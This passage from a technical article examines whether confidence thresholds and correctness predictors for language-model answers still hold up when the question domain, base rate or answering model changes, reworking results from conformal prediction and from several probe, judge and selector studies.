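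This limits the share of *all* answers that are wrong and accepted. The company cares more about the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 12.5% at the same threshold. That share can rise with the threshold if the answers that drop out are more often correct than those that remain. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the method gives no protection for losses that can either rise or fall as the threshold rises, because in the worst case the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) addresses this by splitting the original proof into two steps. The first shows that a loss that moves in only one direction makes the choice of threshold stable, meaning roughly that it depends little on any one example. The second shows that stability controls the risk. The method can therefore work for other losses if the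 operator can show stability some other way.

Both guarantees are averages over the whole population, so the error rate in one group can be much higher than the average. In the easy-and-hard example, 4.4% of source answers are wrong and accepted, with a rate of 2.5% for easy questions and 12% for hard ones. With enough graded answers, an operator could certify this gate for a limit of 5%, but the certificate would cover only the source. On the target, 9.2% of answers are wrong and accepted.

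The 2024 survey *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* calls exchangeability unrealistic in many language applications. Most text generation methods choose each word based on the previous ones, so even data from a single source may not be exchangeable.

### Weighting the source data

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restored the guarantee for covariate shift by weighting each source example. The weight is the likelihood of the example's input on the target divided by its likelihood on the source, and the cut-off becomes a weighted quantile. They tested this on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. Intervals designed to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 90.2% of the time when the test data matched the source, but only 82.2% after they resampled the test data to favour certain inputs. Weighting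 raised this to 90.8%.

In that experiment they knew the true weights. When they estimated the weights instead, the result was 91.0%. They trained a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs, then estimated each input's weight from the classifier's odds that it came from the target. This was an easy test because the inputs had only five variables. A question written in ordinary language can't be described so briefly, and a classifier may separate two benchmarks almost perfectly, which would give a few source examples enormous weights and the rest weights near zero.

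Weighting also reduces precision. Tibshirani and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With 1,000 graded source answers in the easy-and-hard example, the weights of 0.375 and 3.5 give an effective size of 390, because the 200 hard answers have to represent 70% of the target.

Sometimes the operator needs to know only what share of the questions falls into each of a few groups. Tibshirani and colleagues imagine a hospital that tells another what share of its patients belong to a sensitive category, without identifying them. If patients within each category are alike at both hospitals, the weights can be calculated from those shares. The same method works for the easy and hard questions, provided that someone can sort them without knowing which answers are correct.

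*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the standard weighted method also assumes a target that does not depend on the source data. An operator who chooses which questions to send to the gate after looking at the source results violates this assumption.

For label shift, Podkopaev and Ramdas adjust the conformal cut-off using class weights, which the method of Lipton and colleagues estimates from ungraded data. A gate needs only two weights, whereas covariate shift requires one for every possible question. The same weights can recalibrate scores, but the bound on the resulting error grows with the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. When the base rate in the contract example falls from 70% to 40%, that ratio is 3.5, and the bound allows the calibration error on the target to be seven times that on the source, even with exact weights.

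They also describe a version that needs no weights because it sets a separate cut-off for each class. A gate can do the same by choosing its threshold using only the wrong source answers. In the contract example, a threshold of 0.95 accepts 2 of the 30 wrong answers, which gives a bound of (2 + 1)/(30 + 1), or 9.7%. The operator can therefore promise that the gate will accept at most 10% of wrong answers on average, whatever the base rate. The promise doesn't cover accepted accuracy, which still depends on the base rate, and it no longer holds if wrong answers start to score higher.

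What if the operator does not know what kind of shift to expect? Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the damage without assuming any particular kind. For source examples with weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, fixed in advance,

loss of guaranteed probability ≤ Σ *wᵢdᵢ* / (1 + Σ *wᵢ*)

Here *dᵢ* measures how much the distribution of the whole dataset changes if source example *i* swaps places with the new one. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. If the examples are independent and the source and target distributions are a distance *t* apart, *dᵢ* is at most 2*t* − *t*².

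If the share of easy questions falls from 80% to 78%, *t* is 0.02 and the guarantee weakens by at most four percentage points. If the share falls to 30%, *t* is 0.5 and the bound allows a loss of 75 points, which would reduce a 90% guarantee to 15%. A bound this loose doesn't help in choosing a threshold, though the real loss may be much smaller, and a tighter version of the bound compares only the prediction errors.

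The result is more useful for gradual drift, where recent examples should get more weight than old ones. On Australian electricity data, Barber and colleagues found that the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while the coverage of their weighted version stayed close to it. They acknowledge that the bound is meaningless unless the user knows enough about the likely changes to choose good weights. Setting every weight to zero removes the loss, but the interval then includes every possible value.

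### Why ungraded data cannot settle the matter

All these corrections depend on an assumption about the shift, and it is often impossible to tell from ungraded target data which assumption is true. In the contract example, suppose the ungraded target scores have the distribution that a base-rate shift from 70% to 40% would produce. A covariate shift that left the scores calibrated could have produced the same distribution, in which case the base rate would be the average score, 61%. For the gate at 0.75, accepted accuracy is 67% under the first explanation and 86% under the second. The gate meets the company's 85% target only under the second explanation, and the company cannot determine which one is right by collecting more ungraded scores.

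Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove this in general in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even with perfect knowledge of the labelled source and of the target's inputs, an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target is identifiable only if the assumptions leave a single possibility for how target labels depend on inputs. If two possibilities remained, a classifier could choose the label less likely under the first on every input where they disagree. It would make more errors if the first were true than if the second were, but the available data would be the same in both cases.

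The same paper proposes a practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence. The method sets a threshold so that the share of source predictions scoring above it equals the source accuracy, then estimates target accuracy as the share of target predictions scoring above the same threshold. The estimate covers all target predictions, not only those a gate would accept.

The method's estimate is accurate only if the number of wrong predictions above the threshold equals the number of correct ones below it, so that the two errors cancel. In the contract example, the threshold has to admit 70 answers, made up of the top 64 and six of the 20 scored 0.50. On average, 11 of those 70 are wrong, and 11 correct answers fall below the threshold. After a pure base-rate shift to 40%, every hundred answers include 22 wrong ones above the threshold and about 6 correct ones below it, so the method estimates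 an accuracy of 56%. If the true figure were 61%, that estimate would also be wrong, but by less.

The method did better on real classifiers than this example suggests. Garg and colleagues tested it on image and text datasets after recalibrating the scores on source data. On newly collected photographs for ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images, the version based on entropy was off from the true accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for averaging the model's confidence. Errors grew when the target contained subtypes of each class that were absent from training. On one such dataset of non-living things, the method was off by 18.3 points and average confidence by 29.9.

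They also analyse a simplified case that explains some of the method's success, in which a classifier relies partly on a misleading feature. The classifier is always right when this feature agrees with the true label and sometimes wrong when it disagrees. The threshold falls among the examples where it disagrees, so the estimate stays correct however common those examples become. This change is a covariate shift like the one between easy and hard questions, except that all the errors belong to one group. If the examples within a group also change, the estimate can be biased. For instance, shrinking the range of the informative feature makes the method overestimate accuracy.

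Later work has not removed the limit. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) considers methods that return a set of answers guaranteed to contain the correct one with a chosen probability. The guarantee must hold for every possible target with the same inputs. Without target labels, the worst-case average size of the sets is at least the guaranteed probability times the number of possible answers. For a 90% guarantee on four-option questions, that is 3.6 options, so the sets barely narrow down the answer.

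Doula's own method avoids this problem by assuming that differences in the model's uncertainty reflect differences in how well it predicts the true labels. The method uses pairs of inputs that show the same case in two forms, such as radar and colour images of one place, to convert labelled source examples into the target's form. It then compares the model's uncertainty on converted and real target inputs, and enlarges the prediction sets if the model is more uncertain on the real ones. The guarantee holds only as far as the assumption does, and the assumption would fail if the model became confidently wrong on the target.

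Theory can also assume less than a pure base-rate or covariate shift. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) identifies the target distribution from unlabelled data when the inputs within each class may also change in a restricted way. Its conditions include that every class still occurs and that no class's input distribution is a mixture of the others'.

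An operator who cannot justify any such assumption has to grade some target answers. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, calculate how many labels are needed to set a separate threshold for each class. Their procedure gives no usable threshold until it has a minimum number of labelled examples per class, which is 42 for two classes, a 90% guarantee and 95% confidence. If the two classes are correct and wrong answers, and 93% of answers are correct, the operator has to grade about 600 answers to find 42 wrong ones. The thresholds would still be rough, and halving the permitted error in them takes about four times as many labels.

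## Experiments that move a fixed threshold to another benchmark

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a model on SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on mixtures of SQuAD and five other datasets. The model could decline to answer, and the goal was to answer as many questions as possible while staying accurate. Declining whenever the model gave its answer a low probability worked poorly, because the model was overconfident on unfamiliar questions. With this rule, the model could answer 48% of the questions at 80% accuracy. Using a separate classifier to predict the model's errors raised the figure to 56%. Training the classifier on some unfamiliar data helped, even when that data came from a different dataset than the one in the test.

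Coverage at 80% accuracy measures what a signal can do with the right threshold for the test data. An operator has to pick the threshold before seeing those data, so some recent studies have kept it fixed across benchmarks. Their results range from near-total failure to clear improvement. Differences in base rates and in how the studies measure success account for much of this variation.

### From Wikipedia passages to six other datasets

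Alves and Vermeersch tested a probe that predicts whether an answer from Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, is correct. The probe uses the model's hidden state at the last token. They trained it on about 75,000 graded answers to questions from SQuAD, plus a few from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Then they applied the frozen probe, with a threshold of 0.5, to 8,724 questions from six other datasets.

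| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 81% | 65% |
| Accepted accuracy at 0.5 | 95% | 88% |
| Correct answers accepted at 0.5 | 76% | 63% |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Coverage at 95% accuracy, threshold re-chosen | 62.1% | 20.7% |

An operator who expected 5% of accepted answers to be wrong would have found that 12% were. Choosing a new threshold restores the accuracy but not the coverage. The last row is a best case, because Alves and Vermeersch chose the new threshold on the same target answers they used to evaluate it.

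The change of domain was fairly mild. Every target question came with a passage, as in SQuAD, and the prompt and grading rules stayed the same. The study covers only one small model, and 98.5% of the source answers used for evaluation come from SQuAD.

In training, 75% of the answers were correct, and Alves and Vermeersch gave each correct answer a third of the weight of a wrong one to balance the two groups. A probe that fits this weighted data perfectly gives a score of 0.5 to an answer whose true odds of being correct are 3 to 1, which is a 75% chance rather than 50%. The 0.5 threshold therefore accepts any answer that is at least as likely to be correct as the average training answer. After a pure base-rate shift to 65%, a score of 0.5 would mean a 65% chance.

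### How much of the loss the base rate explains

Alves and Vermeersch attribute the loss to the lower base rate and changed score distributions, and say that their data do not separate the two effects. But their published acceptance rates allow a rough separation. The calculations below use rounded figures and do not appear in their paper.

On the source, the probe accepts 76.1% of correct answers and 17.9% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.25. If only the base rate changed, to the target's 65.4%, the accepted accuracy would be

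0.654 × 0.761 / (0.654 × 0.761 + 0.346 × 0.179) = 0.89

The actual figure is 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 0.89. The base rate alone predicts a drop of about six points, and the actual drop is about seven. Because 0.88 is rounded from a value between 0.875 and 0.885, the unexplained part of the drop is between 0.5 and 1.5 points.

The probe's scores also changed noticeably. It accepted 63% of correct answers, down from 76%, and about 16% of wrong ones, down from 18%. If these rates had stayed the same, the change in base rate alone would have lowered coverage from 65% to 56%, but coverage fell to about 47%. The change in scores therefore reduced coverage about as much as the change in base rate did. It had little effect on accuracy, because the likelihood ratio fell only to about 3.9.

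An operator without graded target answers who used the confusion-matrix method to estimate the base rate from the coverage would get about 50% instead of 65%. The operator would then expect 81% of accepted answers to be correct, which is seven points too low.

The change in base rate also explains most of the coverage lost when the threshold is re-chosen. On the source, the threshold for 97% accuracy accepts 38.2% of all answers, or about 46% of correct answers and 6% of wrong ones. If these rates held at the target's base rate, coverage would be 32% and accepted answers would be 93.5% accurate. Reaching 95% accuracy would require a higher threshold, so coverage would fall below 32% even if the score distributions of correct and wrong answers had not changed. The change in base rate alone would therefore account for at least 30 of the 41 points of coverage lost at 95% accuracy.

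The results differ greatly between the six datasets, which the pooled figures don't show. The last column of the next table gives the accepted accuracy that the base rate alone predicts. That column and the acceptance rates of wrong answers are again calculated from rounded values.

| Dataset | Base rate | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted accuracy | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
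| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 73% | 75% | 36% | 85% | 92% |
| DROP (counting and comparing) | 50% | 48% | 16% | 75% | 81% |
| DuoRC (film plots) | 60% | 50% | 12% | 86% | 86% |
| RACE (school reading tests) | 50% | about 50% | about 13% | about 80% | 81% |
| RelationExtraction (short facts) | 82% | 94% | 27% | 94% | 95% |
| TextbookQA (school science) | 62% | 21% | 4% | 89% | 87% |

On BioASQ, the probe accepts correct answers as often as before but wrong ones twice as often, and the accuracy of accepted answers is seven points below the prediction. The signal itself has changed, so correcting for the base rate would not fix this. On TextbookQA, accuracy is slightly better than predicted, but the gate accepts only about 15% of the answers. A company that monitored only the accuracy of accepted answers would miss this problem, even though its reviewers would have to read the remaining 85% or so.

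The predictions are least accurate on BioASQ and DROP, which also have the lowest AUROCs, at 0.78 and 0.76. The close match for the pooled data therefore comes partly from averaging datasets on which the probe behaves very differently.

Some of the base-rate difference may also come from the grading. SQuAD lists several acceptable answers for its evaluation questions but only one for its training questions. When Alves and Vermeersch graded the source evaluation answers against a single reference, the base rate fell from 81% to 74%, a drop nearly half the size of the gap between source and target.

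### The same cut-off on different signals

Alves and Vermeersch applied the 0.5 threshold to four other signals. One is a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, which they trained to predict correctness from the text of the passage, question and answer. The others are the average token probability, a judge model, and a small "typed-decision" model built to return probabilities for yes-or-no questions. The predicted column again shows the results expected if only the base rate had changed, and most of the acceptance rates of wrong answers are calculated from rounded figures.

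| Signal | Accepted accuracy, source | Predicted for target | Actual on target | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 95% | 89% | 88% | 76% → 63% | 18% → 16% |
| Random forest | 91% | 82% | 76% | 76% → 89% | 32% → 53% |
| Token probability | 89% | 79% | 76% | 87% → 85% | 44% → 51% |
| Judge model | 87% | 75% | 74% | 94% → 93% | 60% → 62% |
| Typed-decision model | 85% | 72% | 72% | 97% → 89% | 70% → 65% |

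The probe and the random forest both accept 76% of correct answers on the source. On the target, the probe becomes stricter and the random forest more lenient. How one signal's threshold transfers is therefore poor evidence of how another's will, even on the same questions and answers.

The judge model looks stable because it withholds few answers. It accepts 94% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones on the source benchmark, and almost the same shares on the target. A gate that accepted every answer would have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 on every dataset, so its accepted accuracy would always match the prediction. A stable signal is useful only if it also separates correct answers from wrong ones.

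Using the same cut-off for different signals can be even less meaningful with long answers. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) scored individual claims in generated biographies and science texts. One of their methods asks a model the same question several times, builds a graph linking each claim to the responses that support it, and scores each claim by how central it is in the graph. With PageRank, one measure of centrality, the scores of all the claims and responses in the graph sum to one. If there are 50 of them, the average score is 0.02, so a threshold of 0.5 would accept almost nothing, even though PageRank was among the best signals for ranking claims. Even a threshold tuned for PageRank would depend on the number of claims and responses in the graph.

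A threshold can also fail on new answers from the same dataset. Alves and Vermeersch trained a linear classifier on text embeddings and chose a threshold that gave 97% accuracy among the source evaluation answers it accepted. It accepted only 2.8% of the answers, or about 300. When they repeatedly chose the threshold on 90% of the answers and tested it on the rest, accuracy was 94.2%, so the error rate was nearly double the intended 3%. The probe, which accepted far more answers, met its accuracy targets in the same test. Researchers who compare target results only with tuned source results may blame the new domain for errors caused by choosing a threshold on too few answers.

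### HalluScan and the share of errors

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) reports a much more severe failure. The study tests six methods for detecting errors in the answers of four small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 50 questions from each of three benchmarks, for a total of 200 answers per benchmark. The base rate of correct answers was 7% on TruthfulQA, 26% on Natural Questions (real search queries) and 97.5% on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice school science).

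For each benchmark, Cherif picks the threshold that gives the highest F1 for detecting errors, then applies it to the other benchmarks. F1 here combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are flagged. The table shows averages over the six methods, plus a row for flagging every answer, which needs no detector.

| Threshold tuned on | F1 on ARC-Challenge | F1 on Natural Questions | F1 on TruthfulQA |
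|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None: flag everything | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The last row gives the F1 of flagging every answer. If a share *p* of answers is wrong, this rule catches every error and a share *p* of its flags is right, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). That is 0.96 on Natural Questions, where 93% of answers are wrong, and 0.05 on ARC-Challenge, where 2.5% are. Flagging everything therefore appears to transfer well to Natural Questions and very poorly to ARC-Challenge, just as a threshold tuned on TruthfulQA does.

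The tuned thresholds do worse than flagging everything on both benchmarks where errors are common. Even without any transfer, a full search for the best F1 on TruthfulQA should have scored about 0.96 there, because it could have chosen to flag everything. The reported 0.85 suggests a restricted search or a calculation error.

The results in the first row are no better evidence of detection. Flagging a random 28% of the Natural Questions answers would give an F1 of 0.41, and flagging a random 25% of the TruthfulQA answers would give 0.39. Three of the six methods initially gave correct answers higher error scores than wrong ones, and Cherif reversed their scores after seeing the labels. Even then, their pooled AUROCs were close to random, at 0.53, 0.51 and 0.45.

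The ARC-Challenge figures depend on five wrong answers out of 200, all from the same model. An exact 95% confidence interval for that error rate runs from about 0.8% to 5.7%, and it would be wider if it accounted for the four models answering the same 50 questions. Detecting one more or one fewer of the five errors would change the share caught by 20 percentage points.

Cherif concludes that operators need to calibrate thresholds for each domain, because no universal threshold can suit error rates that differ 37-fold. This advice is sensible and follows from the base rates alone. The transfer results do not show whether the score distributions also changed, because the reported F1 values would be much the same if the distributions had stayed constant.

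### Frozen thresholds for questions about images

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) report a favourable result in *SIEVES*. Their system answers questions about images and has to zoom in on the part of the image that supports its answer. A smaller model, the selector, then gives separate scores for whether the answer is correct, whether the system zoomed in on the right part, and whether the answer fits what that part shows. The confidence score is a weighted sum of these scores. For comparison, Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained a selector of the same size to predict only correctness.

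They trained both selectors on answers from Pixel-Reasoner, an open model. For the transfer test, they chose each selector's threshold on held-out questions from Thyme-MC, one of the training sources. They then applied the thresholds unchanged to answers from o3, an OpenAI model, on five new benchmarks. Both the questions and the answering model differed from those in training.

The score is the number of correct accepted answers minus twice the number of wrong accepted answers, per 100 questions. Withheld answers count as zero. Accepting an answer breaks even when it has a two-thirds chance of being correct, as with the cost-based thresholds described earlier.

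The next table adds the score for accepting everything, calculated from the accuracy that Rodriguez and Rohrbach report for o3 with zooming. The selectors' scores on V* Bench are calculated from the published averages.

| Benchmark | Base rate | Accept everything | Correctness only | SIEVES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench (fine detail) | 86% | 57.7 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| HR-Bench (very large images) | 82% | 46.0 | 10.4 | 17.9 |
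| MME-RealWorld-Lite (charts, maps and photographs) | 59% | −23.9 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| VizWiz (photographs by blind users) | 47% | −59.3 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| AdVQA (questions written to fool models) | 72% | 17.2 | 8.4 | 14.3 |
| Average | 69% | 7.5 | 6.6 | 12.2 |

SIEVES beats the simpler selector on all five benchmarks, which is good evidence that scoring the visual evidence helps. SIEVES also keeps the score positive on the two hardest benchmarks, where accepting every answer would push it well below zero.

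On the other three benchmarks, however, accepting everything would have scored higher, and the difference is large on V* Bench and HR-Bench. The transferred threshold is too strict there. If the accepted answers are at least as accurate as the average answer, those on HR-Bench add at least 0.46 points each on average. The total of 17.9 then means that the gate accepted at most 39% of the answers, although 82% were correct. By the same reasoning, it accepted at most 27% on V* Bench.

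If the threshold had been far too lenient, the scores on VizWiz and MME-RealWorld-Lite would have been negative. But a threshold so strict that it accepts only a few correct answers still scores above zero, so a positive score on every benchmark doesn't show that the threshold was close to the best one for any of them.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach also show how much the answering model matters. On V* Bench, they found the highest coverage that SIEVES could reach with at most 5% of accepted answers wrong, choosing the threshold on V* Bench itself:

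| Answering model | Base rate | Coverage at 95% accuracy | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Reasoner | 80.5% | 9.7% | 4.6 |
| o3 | 85.9% | 23.1% | 3.1 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 94.3% | 95.0% | 1.15 |

Each row uses the same questions and selector. The last column, calculated from the base rates, gives the likelihood ratio a gate needs to reach 95% accuracy. For Gemini-3-Pro, withholding a few wrong answers is enough. Switching to a more accurate model while keeping the threshold fixed can therefore raise accepted accuracy, even if the selector separates correct from wrong answers no better than before.

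### Claims in long answers

Bouchard and colleagues tested long answers on two sets of topics with nearly the same base rate. They asked five language models to write biographies, using prompts from the FactScore benchmark, and then to write facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. They used one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to split the texts into claims and check them against Wikipedia, then measured how well various signals ranked the claims.

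| Model | Base rate, biographies → science and geography | Best AUROC, biographies → science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% → 71% | 0.80 → 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% → 69% | 0.76 → 0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% → 68% | 0.78 → 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 79% → 74% | 0.73 → 0.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69% → 73% | 0.79 → 0.67 |

The base rate changes by at most about five points, and it rises for two of the five models, but AUROC falls for all five. A base-rate shift cannot change AUROC, so the score distributions must have changed. An operator who checked only the base rate would have missed this. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, no odds correction could recover the lost accuracy, because the base rate is nearly the same in both datasets.

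Bouchard and colleagues also removed the claims with the lowest scores and measured the accuracy of the rest. Removing half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. Accuracy improved for every model and dataset, though by varying amounts.

These improvements do not show that a threshold transfers, because the cut-offs were percentiles and the score a claim needed could differ in every case. Setting a percentile requires only the scores, not graded answers, and it keeps coverage constant. But when fewer answers are correct, constant coverage lets in more errors. In the contract example, the base-rate shift to 40% cuts coverage at the fixed threshold from 64% to 48%. To keep accepting 64%, the company would have to add many of the answers that scored 0.50, and accuracy among accepted answers would be 56% instead of 67%.

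The base rate also depends on whether claims or sentences are scored. In the same biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of claims but only 46% of sentences were correct, because one false claim can make a whole sentence false. Someone who tuned a threshold on claims and applied it to sentences would therefore be using it at a very different base rate.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses a confidence threshold to decide how much detail to keep in a long answer. The system splits the answer into claims and prompts the model for its confidence in each. If a claim falls below the threshold, the model writes a series of vaguer versions. The system keeps the most specific version that meets the threshold, or drops the claim if none does. For example, an exact date of birth might become a year or a century.

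Across five models and two benchmarks, this method gave a better trade-off between errors and information than removing uncertain claims altogether. It improved the error rate, averaged over all levels of coverage, by up to 36%. Because that average covers the whole range of thresholds, it gives little information about how one fixed threshold would perform on another benchmark. Goren and colleagues also offer a procedure for choosing a threshold that meets a target error rate with high probability, under the usual assumption that new answers resemble the old ones.

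A threshold that is too strict should do less harm in this system than in an ordinary gate, because the system may keep a failed claim in a vaguer form. Vaguer claims are also more likely to be true, so rewriting raises the share of correct claims in addition to any effect of selection. A good result could therefore come from the rewriting even if the confidence scores transferred poorly.

### One result under four measures

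Studies can reach opposite conclusions about similar gates simply because they measure success differently. The next table applies these studies' measures to Alves and Vermeersch's probe at its fixed threshold of 0.5. The last column shows the better of two rules that ignore the scores, accepting everything or withholding everything. All the probe's figures except accepted accuracy and the F1 for correct answers are calculated from its rounded acceptance rates.

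| Measure | Source | Target | Best rule without scores, on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted accuracy | 95% | 88% | 65% |
| F1 for correct answers | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| F1 for errors, as in HalluScan | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Correct minus twice wrong, per 100 answers, as in SIEVES | 55 | 30 | 0 |

If the operator needs 95% accuracy among accepted answers, the threshold fails, though it still does far better than accepting everything. Its F1 for correct answers is lower than that of accepting everything. Its F1 for errors is higher on the new datasets, but only because errors are more common there. The threshold has a substantial benefit on the measure from *SIEVES*, on which accepting everything would score −4 and withholding everything would score zero.

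The choice of measure explains the favourable results better than similar base rates or keeping the same signal. In *SIEVES*, any gate that avoids heavily penalised mistakes scores well, however few answers it accepts, while HalluScan's F1 mostly follows the share of errors in each benchmark. Similar base rates don't explain the results, since base rates in the *SIEVES* test range from 47% to 86%, wider than the gap between source and target for Alves and Vermeersch. Keeping the same signal doesn't explain them either, since the same probe accepts 94% of correct answers on RelationExtraction and 21% on TextbookQA.

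## Experiments on whether a signal still ranks answers in a new domain

An operator can fix a misplaced threshold by grading some answers from the new domain and adjusting it. This works only if correct answers still tend to score higher than wrong ones. If they don't, no threshold is much use, and rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't help.

If correct and wrong answers have the same score distribution in the target domain, the gate accepts the same share of both at every threshold. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the accuracy of accepted answers equals the base rate. In the contract example, 70% of accepted answers would be correct at any threshold, and the answers sent to reviewers would contain no more errors than a random sample.

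An AUROC below 0.5 is worse, because wrong answers then tend to score higher than correct ones. Suppose the scores in the contract example were reversed, so that the 40 answers in the most accurate group scored 0.25 and the 16 in the least accurate group scored 0.95. The AUROC would fall from 0.83 to 0.17. The gate at 0.75 would accept 36 answers, and 14 of them (39%) would be correct. If the company raised the threshold to 0.95 for safety, the accuracy of accepted answers would drop to 25%.

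A reversed signal is still informative, since subtracting every score from 1 would bring the AUROC back to 0.83. But the operator has to know that the signal is reversed, and can't learn this from ungraded answers. Ten correct and ten wrong answers from the target domain are enough to detect a reversal this strong, because the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.1 with that many answers. Distinguishing an AUROC of 0.60 from guessing takes about 65 correct and 65 wrong answers.

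### A probe that reverses on new data

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on four other datasets. They gave each model a question together with a correct or wrong answer, a method called teacher forcing, rather than using answers the models had generated. They then took the hidden state at the last token. The probe reduces this state to the five directions most closely related to correctness, then fits a linear classifier.

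The next table gives the AUROC of the TruthfulQA probe on each dataset. FEVER contains factual claims to verify, SciQ contains science questions, and HaluEval contains correct and made-up answers. The last column is for a new probe that Cho and colleagues trained on HaluEval itself.

| Model | TruthfulQA | FEVER | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | HaluEval | HaluEval, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
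| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.98 |

The TruthfulQA figures come from questions not used to train the probes, so an ordinary held-out test did not show how the probes would perform on other datasets. On SciQ and CommonsenseQA, most probes do little better than guessing. On HaluEval, five of the six clearly tend to score wrong answers above correct ones. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the result for Qwen2-7B means that wrong answers scored about one standard deviation higher on average than correct ones.

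Cho and colleagues attribute the failure to the old probe's direction. The new probe's near-perfect AUROC shows that the hidden states do separate HaluEval's correct answers from its wrong ones, but along a different direction. The cosine between the two probes' directions has an absolute value of 0.08, so they are nearly at right angles. This explains why the old probe fails to rank the answers well, but not why it ranks them backwards, since a direction unrelated to correctness would usually give an AUROC near 0.5.

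Because of the teacher forcing, these results measure how well the signal detects wrong answers that someone else supplied. A deployed gate has to score the model's own answers, and its ranking of those might transfer better or worse.

### Transfer between similar tasks

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, studied a signal that needs no access to hidden states. They asked 20 models whether each could answer questions from six benchmarks. They then used the models' reasoning about their own ability to train a simple classifier that predicts whether a model's answer will be correct. Its inputs are counts of features such as hedges ("maybe"), self-corrections ("wait"), digits and sentences.

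For five of the benchmarks, they tested each classifier on the other four. Only three of these 20 transfers clearly beat guessing. Two were between MathBench and Omni-MATH, both collections of mathematics problems, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.68. The third was from SQuAD to LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, at 0.67. The reverse transfer, from LegalBench to SQuAD, reached only 0.51, and the remaining 16 were all near 0.50. (Moran and Whiting removed the passages from SQuAD, so their version tests recall instead of reading.)

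The classifiers had little ability even on their own benchmarks, where they scored between 0.62 and 0.77. The few that transferred kept much of that ability. An operator could use a maths-trained classifier on other maths problems, but would have no reason to expect it to work on factual questions.

Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, reports a similar divide for probes that predict correctness before the model answers. One kind of probe learned directly from graded answers. Another, the distilled probe, learned to reproduce the scores of a probe that uses the hidden state after the answer. That hidden state gives better predictions, but it is available only after the model has generated the answer.

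Kale used five open models and nine datasets on factual recall, logic and mathematics. When the new dataset was from the same domain, increasing the training set from 25 to 500 examples reduced the distilled probes' average calibration error from 0.40 to 0.27. Across domains, the error stayed between 0.55 and 0.63 for both kinds of probe at every training size. The distilled probes had the lower error at only three of the seven sizes.

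These errors are very large. Giving every answer a score of 0.5 would have produced an error of at most 0.15, because Kale chose the questions so that neither correct nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a dataset. But the errors do not show that the probes lost their ability to rank answers, because Kale gives no AUROC for the cross-domain tests. If 40% of answers are correct and nearly all answers, correct or wrong, score close to 1, the calibration error is about 0.6, even if the small differences between scores rank the answers perfectly.

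### Predictors trained on many models' answers

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) achieved much better transfer. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to predict from a question and the full response whether the answer is correct. The training data were about 10,000 graded answers from each of eight models to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects.

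They tested this general predictor on two models absent from its training data, and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. For each test they also trained a specific predictor on answers from the target model or dataset.

| What changes | AUROC, general | AUROC, specific | Calibration error, general | Calibration error, specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering model (Phi-3-mini) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.017 | 0.026 |
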